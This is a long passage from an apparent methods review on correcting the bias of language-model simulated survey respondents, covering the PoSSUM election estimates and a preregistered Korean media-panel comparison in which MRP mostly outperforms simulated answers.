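PoSSUM uses the 2020 results in its quotas, in one of its four prompts, in the stratification frame and in the regression. This leaves the simulated answers with less to do than it might seem. Suppose that 48 per cent of a state's voters chose Trump in 2020 and 52 per cent chose Biden. If the simulated answers show 95 per cent of the Trump voters staying with Trump and 7 per cent of the Biden voters switching to him, his new share is

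0.48 × 95 + 0.52 × 7 = 49.2 per cent.

The 48 and the 52 come from the frame, and only the 95 and the 7 come from the simulated answers. The frame's figures are nearly exact because Cerina adjusted it to the official results. If the simulated answers had shown every voter repeating their 2020 choice, the estimate would have been 48 per cent, little more than a point away.

A forecast that nothing would change from 2020 is therefore a natural baseline. It would have called 45 of 51 states correctly, missing the six that changed sides. PoSSUM called five of those six correctly. The baseline's error on each state's margin equals the state's swing, which ranged from about 1 point in Washington to more than 10 in New York. Calculated from the official results, the baseline's RMSE is about 5 points across all the states, compared with 7.3 for PoSSUM. PoSSUM did better in the seven swing states,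 with an RMSE of 3 points compared with nearly 4 for the baseline.

The rank correlation of 0.97 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because states keep much the same order from one election to the next. In the 2020 test, the uniform swing kept the states in their 2016 order and still had a correlation of 0.99 with the true margins.

Fitting the same model without the simulated answers would directly measure how much they contributed, but neither study reports doing this. Cerina raises the question and adds that GPT-4o might have done as well with demographic profiles alone, without any posts.

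Some indirect evidence suggests that the simulated answers add information. Cerina and Duch measured how much of the state-to-state variation in the 2020 swing their estimates explained. The ten-post sample explained 22 per cent for the Democrats and more than 40 per cent for the Republicans, compared with about 60 per cent for FiveThirtyEight. A uniform swing explains none of it by definition. But the regression also included each state's demographic make-up and COVID-19 deaths, which could account for some of the explained swing without any posts.

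In 2024, Cerina tested the effect of removing users for whom GPT-4o had mostly guessed at least one of the traits or votes that the model needs. This excluded 2,814 of the 4,982 responses and left only 377 in the last poll. The state estimates became much less accurate, although their average error against Trump shrank. Cerina concludes that even GPT-4o's guesses contain useful information, since pure noise would not have helped. But a smaller sample also increases shrinkage, and the remaining users were more Republican, so the test does not isolate the value of the guesses.

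Asking a language model directly gives much worse results. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, examined nine set-ups of commercial models that predicted daily, during the 2024 campaign, the percentage of voters who would view each candidate favourably. The prompts contained no profiles. All nine set-ups overestimated Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60 per cent, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o's was above 80. Internet access did not reliably help. PoSSUM used a version of GPT-4o and missed the average state margin by only 2.6 points. The comparison is loose because favourability is not the same as a vote, but that difference alone cannot explain so large a gap. The posts, the quotas and the 2020 data together evidently kept most of the model's bias toward Harris out of PoSSUM's estimates, but nobody has measured how much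 each contributed.

### Why elections are an easy test

An error in the national balance affects all 51 state results at once, as the shift toward Biden did in 2020, so two elections provide closer to two separate tests than to a hundred.

Vote choice is also unusually easy to predict. Most people vote for the same party as last time, official results show how each state voted in the last election, and national polls measure current support before the vote. A new policy question usually has none of these advantages, so the frame would have no column for people's earlier answers, and the offset would need a national figure that might not exist.

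Support for Kennedy and West is the closest thing to a new question in these tests, because no voter had a past vote for either of them and no state had a past result. PoSSUM overestimated both by close to 3 points or more. The Libertarian candidate's party had a 2020 vote share in every state, and PoSSUM estimated his support with little error. One would expect this pattern if much of PoSSUM's accuracy came from past results, but three minor candidates are too few to prove it, and the Libertarian may simply have been easier to recognise from posts.

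Cerina and Duch expect their method to work for most opinions that people express online, provided that users post about the topic often and clearly, the language model can infer their traits, and researchers have a recent frame and a reliable national figure. They expect it to fail on taboo subjects, which people avoid in public, and on mundane ones, such as brands of razors or coffee. They did not test these expectations outside elections.

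The test is not easy to repeat in later elections. Cerina and Duch's manuscript, dated December 2025, describes only the 2024 polls as a live use of the method. Newer versions of GPT-4o were available during that campaign, but they refused so many requests to infer users' traits that Cerina kept using the May 2024 version. Cerina and Duch also warn that AI-written accounts are becoming harder to distinguish from those of real people. A poll that sampled such accounts would be using one language model to label text written by another.

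## How can a small human sample teach the model the size of the bias?

Most survey questions never get an official result, so a researcher has to ask some people the question to measure the error in the simulated answers. Even a few dozen respondents help, but they can't fill many cells. With 50 respondents and the fourteen sex-by-age cells of the Korean media survey, a cell gets three or four people on average and some cells get none. The statistical model has to use the language model's error in the filled cells to estimate its error in the empty ones.

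Kim compared three ways of combining simulated answers with a calibration sample, and they give different estimates for an empty cell, meaning a group with no respondents in the sample. Suppose the question is whether people watch short videos online, the calibration sample contains no women in their fifties, and 70 per cent of the simulated women in that group say yes. With the numbers used below, the three methods estimate 70, 58 and 55.5 per cent for this cell.

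### The simulated rate as a prior

A researcher can use the simulated rate in each cell as the centre of that cell's prior. If p₀ is the simulated rate, κ the number of respondents the prior counts for, and y the number of people who say yes out of the n in the cell, then

estimate = (y + p₀κ) / (n + κ)

This is the pooling formula from the example of the ten women, with the simulated rate in place of 50 per cent. If κ is 20 and the calibration sample had included ten women in their fifties, four of whom said yes, the estimate would be (4 + 14) / (10 + 20), or 60 per cent. With no such women, y and n are both zero and the estimate is

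(0 + 0.70 × 20) / (0 + 20) = 70 per cent.

κ cancels out, so the estimate is 70 per cent whatever its value. Kim's model estimates one κ for all cells by comparing human and simulated rates where both exist. If they differ a lot, κ falls and the prior for the empty cell gets wider. Its standard deviation is about 3 points when κ is 200, 10 points when κ is 20 and 19 points when κ is 5. But its centre doesn't move. Even if the language model ran 12 points too high in all the other cells, the estimate for women in their fifties would stay at 70 per cent.

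The fixed centre causes this problem, not the language model. Kim replaced the simulated rates with rates from an earlier human survey and got the same result, with the estimate for a held-out cell equal to the old rate. The hierarchical models described so far avoid the problem because their groups share a centre that the data can move.

This method is reasonable in cells that do contain people, where the question is how large κ should be. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) define a simulator's worth as the number of random respondents whose average answer would have the same mean squared error as the simulator's. They prove that this number is the best weight to give the simulator. Combining 100 respondents with a simulator worth 20 gives an estimate as accurate as one from 120 respondents. On 961 questions from seven older survey programmes, sixteen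 language models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each.

The weight doesn't have to be exact. Averaged over many questions, any weight up to twice the best one gives a lower mean squared error than using the respondents alone, and a weight three times the best one raises that error by at most 12.5 per cent. On a single question where the language model is badly wrong, even the weight that is best on average can make the estimate worse.

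### Subtracting the bias measured in other cells

Another method estimates the average bias in the cells that have human answers and subtracts it from the simulated rate in every cell. If the simulated rates are on average 12 points above the human ones, the estimate for women in their fifties is 70 − 12 = 58 per cent. Unlike the prior, this estimate depends on the rest of the calibration sample. If the average gap were 5 points, the estimate would be 65 per cent.

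The subtraction can produce impossible estimates, such as −7 per cent for a cell with a simulated rate of 5 per cent. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026), an earlier study of the same survey, found that limiting corrected rates to between 0 and 100 per cent reduced the error. Working on the logit scale avoids impossible estimates. If the bias were the difference between 62 and 50 per cent, which is 0.49 on that scale, the correction would lower the cell at 70 per cent to 59 per cent and the cell at 5 per cent to 3 per cent.

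The correction has its own error because the calibration sample is small. Suppose 50 people answer and about half say yes. The standard error of their average is √(2500 / 50), or about 7 points, and the estimated bias has the same standard error. Subtracting this estimate replaces the original bias with an error of about 7 points, which helps if the bias is 12 points but makes things worse if it is 4. With 400 respondents, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the correction would help in both cases.

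Kim saw this happen when the source was already accurate. The earlier wave of the Korean survey was off by 3.7 points on average. Correcting it with 100 new respondents raised the error to 5.6 points, and using 800 lowered it only to 3.3. The simulated rates were much further off, so correcting them helped even with 50 respondents.

A more detailed correction needs more data. Kim's straight line in age can catch a stereotype that a single shift would miss. But if a researcher has 50 respondents spread evenly over six age bands and wants to correct the next older band, the standard error is about 7 points with a single shift and about 16 with a straight line. The line does worse because the effect of an error in its slope grows with distance from the sample's average age. It is worth fitting only if the bias changes steeply with age.

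The form that suits the data depends on the language model. In Kim and Cho's study, Google's Gemini exaggerated differences between age groups, whereas EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG, mostly gave rates that were too high, as if it tended to say yes. Kim and Cho first chose the straight line after looking at the errors, which could have made the correction look better than it was. So they also compared five forms, from a single shift to one with age, sex and their interaction. They repeatedly split the calibration sample in half, fitted each form to one half and kept the one that predicted the other half best. They did not use the respondents in the final test to choose the form.

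Partial pooling offers a compromise between a smooth correction and a separate one for every cell. Let b be the bias measured in a cell and b̂ the bias that the fitted line predicts there. Kim and Cho's shrunken bias is

λ × b + (1 − λ) × b̂, with λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the random error in the cell's measured bias, and τ² is the variance of the true biases around the line. With ten respondents in a cell, σ is about 16 points. If τ is 10 points, λ is 0.29. If the measured bias is 25 points and the line predicts 12, the model then subtracts 16 points. A cell without human answers has no measured bias, so the model uses the line's prediction.

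Kim and Cho's formula pulls the groups' biases toward a line, whereas PoSSUM pulled their opinions toward each other, so under the formula two groups can share a correction even if their opinions are far apart.

When researchers know the result for the whole population, they can use an even simpler correction, which Bang and colleagues call an anchor. They ask the language model about both the group and the whole population, and add the difference to the known result. If the model gives 70 per cent for women in their fifties and 62 for everyone, and a survey has found 50 for everyone, the anchored estimate is

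50 + (70 − 62) = 58 per cent.

Anchoring cancels any error that the two simulated figures share. If the two errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, anchoring multiplies the simulator's worth by 1 / (2 × (1 − ρ)). This multiplier is 2.5 when ρ is 0.8 and 1 when ρ is 0.5. Below 0.5, anchoring makes the estimate worse. Bang and colleagues found correlations above that threshold, between 0.68 and 0.89, for the groups in a weekly American poll.

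The anchor and the single shift leave the differences between groups unchanged. In the earlier notation, they correct d but not k. If the real gap between women in their fifties and everyone else is 3 points and the simulated gap is 8, the anchored estimate is still 5 points too high.

### The simulated rate as a predictor

Kim's third method puts the simulated rate into the hierarchical regression as one more predictor, next to sex and age. For cell j,

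logit(p_j) = α + β × sex_j + u_age(j) + γ × (s_j − mean s)

p_j is the share of people in the cell who would say yes, u is an age effect with partial pooling, and s_j is the logit of the simulated rate. The regression estimates γ from the cells that contain people, along with everything else, and then applies it to all cells.

Suppose that the sex and age terms alone would put women in their fifties at 50 per cent, a logit of 0. The simulated logit for this cell is 0.85, and the average simulated logit is 0.41, equivalent to 60 per cent. If γ is 0.5, then

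logit(p) = 0 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.41) = 0.22, or about 55.5 per cent.

The simulation contributes only how far women in their fifties are above its own average, and γ determines how much of that difference the regression uses. If γ is 0, the simulated rates add nothing to what sex and age already predict, so the regression becomes ordinary partial pooling and the estimate is 50 per cent. If γ is 1, the regression uses the full difference and the estimate is 61 per cent, still well below 70 because the overall level comes from the human answers.

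The method can therefore work even when the simulated levels are wrong. If the language model adds the same d to every cell's logit, the average also rises by d, so s_j − mean s doesn't change. If it also stretches the differences between groups by k, a γ of 1/k undoes the stretching. In the earlier example, the two groups had true effects of 0.4 and −0.4, d was 0.3 and k was 2.5. The simulated logits are 1.3 and −0.7, which lie 1 above and 1 below their average. Multiplying these differences by 0.4 recovers the true effects exactly. The researcher couldn't find k without human answers, but the regression uses them to estimate 1/k.

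γ is a single number, so it works best when the language model exaggerates all differences by a similar factor, but real biases are less uniform. If the simulated rate is too high only for women in their fifties, a γ of 0.5 passes on about half of that error. If the simulation mostly repeats the age pattern already in the regression, the data also can't easily separate the effect of γ from the age effects.

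The prior on γ matters because there are so few cells to learn from. Kim used a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so the model gives the simulated rates no weight unless the human answers support doing so. He chose the width by testing the model on artificial data. With a standard deviation of 1 and at most 100 respondents, adding a useless simulation increased the error by 0.6 to 0.7 points. With 0.5, the increase was 0.06 to 0.31 points. The tighter prior works less well when the language model flattens group differences instead of exaggerating them. If k is 0.5, the right γ is 2, which is four standard deviations from the prior mean, and a small calibration sample would not move the estimate that far.

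After bias correction, EXAONE's rates were slightly more accurate than Gemini's, but Gemini's worked better as a predictor in a regression. Kim attributes this to Gemini's pattern of differences between cells, which the regression can rescale, whereas the correction has to start from the simulated levels. He designed the predictor method after seeing the results of the planned comparison, so it needs a test on new data.

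Researchers who have only the published average for each group can use the same idea in a model that Robert Fay and Roger Herriot introduced in 1979. It combines the human average with a regression prediction, and gives the average more weight when it has less random error. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), which applies the model to test scores of AI systems, notes that a good predictor helps most in the smallest groups. Suppose the human average for women in their fifties is 48 per cent with a standard error of 7 points, and the regression predicts 55.5 per cent with a typical error of 5 points. The human average gets a weight of 25 / (25 + 49), about one third, and the combined estimate is 53 per cent. An inaccurate regression also does the most damage in the smallest groups.

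### Priors on regression coefficients

The simulated answers can also supply priors for the effects of traits instead of priors for cells. Human answers from any cell then update these effects, which changes the estimates in all cells, including those with no human answers. Wiśniowski, Sakshaug and colleagues (2020) developed this approach in *Integrating probability and nonprobability samples for survey inference* to combine a small random sample with a larger sample of volunteers. In their simulations, priors from the volunteers' answers reduced the variance and mean squared error of the regression coefficients. A silicon sample could replace the volunteers, although its errors have a different origin.

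How much such a prior helps depends on its width. *Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples* (2023) gives formulas for three versions of the approach. The first ignores the volunteers and uses an extremely wide prior centred on 0. The other two centre the prior on the volunteers' coefficient. The second sets the prior variance to the squared gap between the volunteers' estimate and the random sample's, and the third sets it to the sampling variance of the volunteers' estimate.

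With simulated answers, the last choice can leave the human sample with almost no influence. Suppose support for a policy rises by 0.3 on the logit scale from one age band to the next in the simulation, but by only 0.1 in the human sample, with a standard error of 0.1. A large silicon sample might have a standard error of 0.02. If the researcher uses that as the prior's standard deviation, the estimate is 0.29. If the prior's standard deviation is the gap of 0.2, the estimate is 0.14. The wider prior works because its width reflects the disagreement between the two sources, which is a measure of the bias. But this method uses the human answers twice, once to set the width and once to update the prior, so the interval may be somewhat too narrow.

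Another option is to skip the simulated answers and ask a language model for the priors. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, tried this with three chatbots on data about heart disease and the strength of concrete. The chatbots got the direction of every effect right, but many of the tighter priors they proposed were too narrow. For heart disease, all three proposed priors with a much stronger effect of age than the data showed. They also gave their tighter priors higher confidence than their wider ones, although the tighter priors often fitted the data less well. The study did not use opinion data, but stereotyping produces the same error in surveys, where a trait's effect has the right sign and the wrong size.

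### Discounting the simulated answers

The discount from the section on shrinkage, a power a between 0 and 1 on the likelihood of the simulated answers, also needs human answers to work well. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen described it in 2000 as the power prior:

posterior ∝ initial prior × L(human answers) × L(simulated answers)^a

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and L is the likelihood. In a single cell, N simulated answers count for a × N respondents.

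An example from Hou and Wang shows how small a should be. A human estimate has a standard error of 5 points, about what 100 respondents give. A simulated estimate has a standard error of only 1 point, which corresponds to 2,500 answers, but a bias of 10 points. The weight on the simulated estimate that minimises the expected squared error is

5² / (5² + 1² + 10²) = 25 / 126, or about 0.20.

If the formula leaves out the bias, the simulated answers get a weight of 25 / 26, or 0.96. The power prior gives them the same weight when a = 1, and lowering it to 0.20 requires an a of about 0.01. The 2,500 simulated answers then count as 25 respondents, close to the value of the best simulator that Bang and colleagues tested on the older surveys.

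To choose a, the researcher needs an estimate of the bias. The calibration sample provides one, but its error is large when the sample is small. When a researcher applies the power prior to each cell separately, the calculation is the same as using the simulated rate as a prior with κ = a × N. It therefore has the same weakness, and the estimate in an empty cell is again 70 per cent. In a regression with shared effects, human answers in other cells can change that estimate.

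### Correcting the simulated answers before they become a prior

Discounting reduces the influence of everything in the simulated answers, including what the language model gets right. If the simulation puts all groups in the right order but overestimates each by 10 points, a small value of a discounts the correct order along with the error. Choi and O'Hagan (2026), in *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, argue for removing the bias first, a step they call rectification, so that the corrected answers can safely keep more weight.

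Their default for answers on a numerical scale is quantile mapping. Suppose the question asks people to rate a politician from 0 to 100, and in the calibration sample 60 per cent of the simulated ratings are 70 or lower, while 60 per cent of the human ratings are 55 or lower. Quantile mapping changes every simulated 70 to 55, and changes other simulated ratings to the human rating at the same percentile. This corrects the level and spread of the ratings, so it could undo the lack of variety in simulated answers. It keeps the simulated people in the same order, so it can't help if the language model gave the highest ratings to the wrong people.

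A researcher who only wants an average need only shift the simulated answers until their average matches the human one. For a yes-or-no question, this amounts to subtracting the measured bias. The researcher can then use 58 per cent instead of 70 as the prior's centre for women in their fifties. With κ = 20 and ten respondents, four of whom say yes, the estimate is (4 + 11.6) / 30, or 52 per cent, compared with 60 from the uncorrected prior. If the cell had no respondents, the estimate would be 58 per cent instead of 70.

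The corrected answers can be used in a power prior, but Choi and O'Hagan mainly use them in a Dirichlet process, a prior over the whole distribution of answers instead of a single proportion. They prove that the bias in the final estimate is roughly the bias left after correction times the prior's share of the total weight. If correction leaves a bias of 3 points and the prior has the same weight as the human sample, the final estimate is off by about 1.5 points. If the prior has four times the weight of the human sample, the estimate is off by about 2.4 points.

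The correction is estimated from a small sample, so the final result should include its uncertainty. Choi and O'Hagan recommend drawing a new sample from the human answers with replacement, fitting the correction to it, and repeating this many times. Their method reduced bias and improved coverage in tests on gene-expression data, census data and the classification of skin diseases. They did not test it on simulated opinions, where the bias may differ between the people in the calibration sample and everyone else.

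### Borrowing the bias from a question with a known answer

Sometimes researchers know the true answer to a different question, such as who won an election and by how much. Kim cites a method by William Marble and Joshua Clinton that uses a poll's error on that question to correct its estimates of opinions whose true levels are unknown. A poll that overstates the Democratic vote because it includes too many Democrats will probably also overstate support for policies that Democrats favour.

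The method fits one hierarchical model to several questions, with an effect for each place and question, and estimates how strongly the effects are correlated across questions. It then calculates the shift on the logit scale that would make the vote estimate in each place match the official result. With one known and one unknown question, the expected shift for the unknown question is

shift₂ = ρ × (σ₂ / σ₁) × shift₁

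ρ is the correlation between the two questions' place effects, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. If the vote estimate in a county needs a shift of −0.20, ρ is 0.8 and the standard deviations are equal, the policy estimate shifts by −0.16. A question unrelated to the vote has a ρ of 0 and stays where it is. On polls before Michigan's 2022 elections, using the result for governor in this way cut the county-level error in two other contests by about two thirds.

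A researcher could ask simulated people how they voted as well as what they think of a policy, and transfer the bias in the same way. But the method assumes that errors are as strongly correlated across questions as the place effects are in the survey. This assumption is riskier with simulated people, whose answers are often too consistent from one question to the next. If the simulation gave a ρ of 0.95 and the true correlation between the errors were 0.5, the method would shift the policy estimate in the example by −0.19 instead of −0.10. Estimating ρ from a human survey would avoid part of this problem. The Michigan test used human polls, so it doesn't show how well the transfer works for LLM bias.

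### Pooling the bias across questions, prompts and language models

A researcher who has human and simulated answers to many questions can estimate how the bias varies, and use the result to correct a new question. Let θ be true opinion on the logit scale for cell j and question q, and let m stand for a combination of language model and prompt. In its basic form, the model is

human logit = θ_jq

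simulated logit = θ_jq + δ_jqm

δ_jqm = d + a_q + b_m + c_j + e_jqm

d is the average bias, a_q the part that belongs to the question, b_m the part that belongs to the language model and prompt, and c_j the part that belongs to the cell. e_jqm is whatever remains. Each family except d has its own bell curve around zero, like the state effects in MRP. The remainder e matters because without it the model would treat thousands of simulated answers as almost exact evidence about the other terms.

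For a question with no human answers, a_q is unknown, and the model has to assume that it comes from the same distribution as the others. Suppose that earlier questions give an average bias of 0.49, as in the short-video example, and that a_q has a standard deviation of 0.5. The corrected estimate for a simulated 70 per cent is then about 59 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 35 to 79. This is about as precise as an estimate from 16 respondents. Pooling removes the average bias and gives an interval that reflects the remaining uncertainty, but the estimate for a new question will still be imprecise if the bias varies widely between questions.

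Several studies have tested parts of this model:

- **A joint regression.** *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) combines human and simulated answers about misinformation in one regression. An indicator marks the simulated answers, and its interactions with the predictors measure how much each trait's effect differs between simulated and real people. The method, an elastic net, shrinks small coefficients toward zero, much as priors would. But its purpose was to describe the bias, not to correct estimates.
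- **Transfer between countries.** *Wrong Together* (2026) uses 60 questions from international surveys in twelve countries. The corrections come from human answers in seven of them, and the other five serve as the test. This is the same problem as the empty cell, with a country in place of women in their fifties.
- **Pooling of accuracy.** González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, compared 128 combinations of prompt, language model and question with a Chilean survey and pooled the results in a meta-analysis. Accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on questions about trust but varied a great deal between questions. Accuracy doesn't show whether an answer was too high or too low, so these figures can't supply a δ.

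Tan and Zrnic's method uses errors on earlier questions to set the width of the interval for a new question. It makes the same assumption about a_q but doesn't fit a hierarchical model. None of these studies fits the full model with questions, prompts and language models together, so they don't show how much it would improve on correcting each question separately.

The evidence is clearer that combining language models helps little. Bang and colleagues' combination of sixteen models was worth 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone, and even that overstates the benefit because they chose the weights that worked best on the same questions. When the best model was off by more than 5 points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93 per cent of the time. Most of the bias therefore lies in the terms that the models share, d, a_q and c_j. Adding another model gives a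 better estimate of the differences between models, which are small. Averaging Gemini and EXAONE in Kim's study likewise improved the bias-corrected estimates by less than a point.

Extra prompts have the same limit, because every version can share the same error on the question. Under this model, spreading the human answers over many questions is better than collecting them all on one. A thousand answers to a single question would give a good estimate of that question's a_q but would not show how much a_q varies across questions.

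## Does the corrected estimate beat ordinary survey statistics?

Nearly every correction described so far needs a calibration sample, and a pollster who has one can estimate opinion from it directly, without a language model. A correction can therefore remove most of the error in the simulated answers and still not be worth using. Hou and Wang call for comparisons of estimators under equal survey budgets. The most direct such comparison for small groups is Kim's November 2026 study of the Korea Media Panel Survey. Kim gave ten methods the same human answers and measured how close each came to the full survey's results.

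Ordinary MRP, which uses no simulated answers, beat both of the planned methods that use them, except in the smallest samples. In an exploratory analysis outside his registered plan, Kim added the simulated answers to the MRP model as a predictor, and this improved the estimates for groups missing from the sample.

### The simulated panel

The Korea Information Society Development Institute interviews the members of about 4,000 households every year about their media use. Kim and Cho built the simulated panel for an earlier study of the same survey. They drew about 8,000 profiles, with 200 to 600 in each cell, from NVIDIA's public collection of about a million invented Koreans. The sex, age, education and occupation in these profiles follow official statistics, and a language model wrote the life stories, hobbies and media tastes. Kim and Cho prompted Gemini 3.5 Flash and EXAONE to answer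 the survey's questions in Korean as each person. One Gemini panel cost about 25 dollars.

The uncorrected answers were less accurate than giving every sex-by-age cell the national average, which would have produced an average error of 11.6 points. Gemini's average error was 18.3 points and EXAONE's was 15.1. Gemini underestimated how much older Koreans use digital services, and its figure for video streaming among people in their sixties was 64 points too low.

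The wording of one question also had a large effect. The survey calls short videos an "OTT" service, a term that Koreans associate with subscriptions such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho replaced the term with the names YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok, the share of simulated people who said they watched short videos rose from 32 to 77 per cent with Gemini and from 53 to 81 per cent with EXAONE.

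Kim and Cho then corrected the panel with human answers, which they also used to select the form of the correction, usually a curve in age. With 2,598 respondents, this reduced the error to 4.9 points for Gemini and 4.4 for EXAONE, but the plain cell averages of the same respondents had an error of 3.6. The corrected panel was more accurate only in smaller samples. Plain averages caught up with it somewhere between 430 and 1,730 respondents, and a partially pooled estimate from human answers did so between 250 and 860. Even with about 80 respondents, its error was only 1.4 points lower than the pooled estimate's for Gemini and 2.3 points lower for EXAONE. A second version, which partially pooled each cell's bias toward a fitted line, had errors of 3.3 points for Gemini and 3.5 for EXAONE with 2,598 respondents, but pooling the human answers alone in the same way gave 3.5.

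The correction also went out of date quickly. Fitted to the 2024 survey and applied to simulated answers for 2025, it had an error of 12.0 points for Gemini and 13.1 for EXAONE. Using the 2025 national average for every cell gave an error of 12.0. The earlier study did not include MRP, the method a survey statistician would most likely use for this task.

### The design of the comparison

Kim left children under ten out of the 2024 survey data, which leaves 8,675 people in 4,016 households. He divided them into 14 cells by sex and seven age bands. The eight yes-or-no questions ask whether people use AI services, video streaming, YouTube, short videos, social networks, messaging apps, the metaverse and paid content. The main results use only six, because two of the methods need 2023 answers and the 2023 survey did not ask about AI services or short videos.

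Kim drew 200 calibration samples at each of five sizes (50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 people) and ran every method on the same samples. He drew whole households, as the survey does. He treated the weighted average of each cell in the full survey as the true value.

He tested the methods in three settings. In the simplest, any cell could have respondents in the sample. In the second, a held-out test, he removed one cell at a time from the sample and measured the error only in that cell. In the third, he fitted the methods to the 2024 answers and compared the estimates with the 2025 survey.

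Six of the ten methods use no answers from outside the calibration sample:

- the plain average of each cell
- raking, which reweights respondents until the sample matches the full survey on sex, age and education
- a regression with a straight line in age and an effect of sex
- MRP, with a separate partially pooled effect for each age band and an effect of sex
- simple partial pooling, which pulls every cell toward one common average
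- a single average for all cells, as a minimum standard

Two methods use the previous survey wave, one unchanged and the other as the centre of a prior for each cell. The last two use the simulated rates, one as the centre of such a prior and the other after subtracting a bias that is linear in age. Kim ran these last two separately for Gemini and EXAONE. The comparison tests MRP's multilevel regression but not its poststratification step, which isn't needed because the aim is to estimate the cells and not a total.

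Kim registered the design, the methods and the rule for choosing between them in August 2026, before running the comparison. For each pair of methods, he calculated the difference in error on each of the 200 samples. One method counted as better only if the middle 95 per cent of these differences favoured it, and as better by a useful amount only if the average difference was also at least one point. This strict rule suits a pollster, who has only one sample and wants a method that is reliably better on any sample.

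The registration gives less protection than usual because Kim had already analysed the same survey with Cho and had tried all the methods on samples of 100 people before he wrote down his predictions. He therefore relies mainly on the other sample sizes and on the two harder tests.

### Cells with human answers

The table gives the average error in points on the six main questions when no cell was held out.

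| Method | 50 people | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous wave, unchanged | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Previous wave as prior | 4.60 | 3.82 | 3.38 | 2.87 | 2.47 |
| MRP | 8.76 | 6.48 | 4.93 | 3.79 | 3.02 |
| Simple partial pooling | 10.21 | 7.52 | 5.53 | 4.19 | 3.30 |
| Simulated rates as prior, EXAONE | 10.27 | 7.79 | 6.01 | 4.62 | 3.56 |
| Simulated rates as prior, Gemini | 9.80 | 8.09 | 6.52 | 5.00 | 3.76 |
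| Simulated rates minus bias, EXAONE | 8.66 | 7.98 | 7.41 | 6.97 | 6.76 |
| Simulated rates minus bias, Gemini | 9.17 | 8.45 | 7.85 | 7.32 | 7.06 |
| Regression on age and sex | 10.62 | 9.21 | 8.23 | 7.64 | 7.29 |
| Raking | 13.00 | 10.90 | 8.66 | 6.55 | 4.71 |
| Plain cell averages | 13.04 | 10.89 | 8.67 | 6.54 | 4.71 |
| One average for all cells | 13.00 | 12.21 | 11.73 | 11.44 | 11.30 |

Leaving aside the two methods that use the previous wave, MRP had the lowest error at every size except 50, where it was level with the bias-corrected EXAONE rates. To express its advantage in respondents, Kim fitted a curve to the errors of the plain cell averages:

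error = 57.7 × n^(−0.367)

MRP's error with 100 people was 6.48 points, and the curve for plain averages reaches that value at about 384 people. Partial pooling therefore made 100 respondents as useful as nearly four times that number. The multiple is approximate because the curve was drawn through only five averages, but it stayed between 3.4 and 4.1 at every sample size. Kim had predicted that plain averages would catch up with MRP between 200 and 400 people, but their error was still 1.7 points higher at 800.

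The bias-corrected simulated rates hardly improved as the sample grew. With 800 people, their error was more than twice that of MRP and larger than that of the plain averages. The correction fits a straight line to the language models' bias. A larger sample makes the fitted line more precise, but the real bias doesn't follow a straight line, so the part the line misses stays in the estimate.

Bias subtraction can do better in large samples than the registered comparison shows, if the correction is more flexible. In Kim and Cho's earlier study, which used all eight questions, replacing the straight-line correction with a curve cut the error with 2,598 respondents from 8.3 to 5.0 points for Gemini and from 6.7 to 4.5 for EXAONE. Even so, with 860 or more respondents, the version in that study that selected its own curve was less accurate than partially pooled human answers. The version that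 pooled each cell's bias was at most 0.7 points more accurate than those answers at any sample size.

From 100 people upward, simple partial pooling toward the sample's own average was more accurate than pooling toward the simulated rates of either language model. The simulated differences between groups were worse than assuming no differences. The error with the simulated rates as a prior did fall steadily to about 3.6 points, but this was because of the human answers, which count for more than the prior once there are enough of them.

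The results also did not support the idea that simulated answers are especially useful for new products and services. With 100 people, Kim could not tell whether the corrected rates or MRP did better on any single question, including those on AI services and short videos. With 800, MRP did better on five questions and the simulated panel on none.

### Cells without human answers

A simulated panel should be most useful for a group that the sample missed. Kim's main prediction was that the two methods based on simulated rates would beat MRP and simple partial pooling in held-out cells. In the table below, the three rows marked "exploratory" are methods he added after the registered comparison. Their figures for 200 and 800 people are his published differences added to MRP's error, and may be off by 0.01.

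| Method | 50 people | 200 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous wave, unchanged | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| MRP with Gemini rates as predictor (exploratory) | 8.33 | 5.38 | 3.66 |
| Simulated rates minus bias, EXAONE | 9.52 | 8.40 | 7.88 |
| Stronger MRP (exploratory) | 9.86 | 6.12 | 4.20 |
| Simulated rates minus bias, Gemini | 10.08 | 8.91 | 8.23 |
| MRP with EXAONE rates as predictor (exploratory) | 10.26 | 6.58 | 4.46 |
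| MRP | 11.09 | 6.86 | 4.59 |
| Simulated rates as prior, Gemini | 13.65 | 13.65 | 13.65 |
| One average for all cells | 13.70 | 12.48 | 12.09 |
| Simple partial pooling | 14.21 | 12.87 | 12.62 |
| Simulated rates as prior, EXAONE | 14.42 | 14.42 | 14.43 |

The prior's error did not change with the sample size because the estimate for an empty cell stays at the simulated rate. For EXAONE, this was worse than giving every cell the same average. Testing Kim's prediction took 40 comparisons, with two methods, two language models and five sample sizes, each compared with both MRP and simple partial pooling. The simulated panel was better in 10, MRP or simple partial pooling was better in 22, and 8 were undecided under the rule. In all 10 wins, the bias-corrected rates beat simple partial pooling, which was less accurate in empty cells than a single average.

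The corrected EXAONE rates came closest to beating MRP with a sample of 50 people. Their average error was 1.56 points lower than MRP's, and they were more accurate on 92.5 per cent of the draws. But the middle 95 per cent of the differences ran from 3.79 points better to 0.47 worse, so this did not count as a win under the registered rule. In this dataset, the average advantage was gone by 100 people, and MRP was clearly better from 400 upward.

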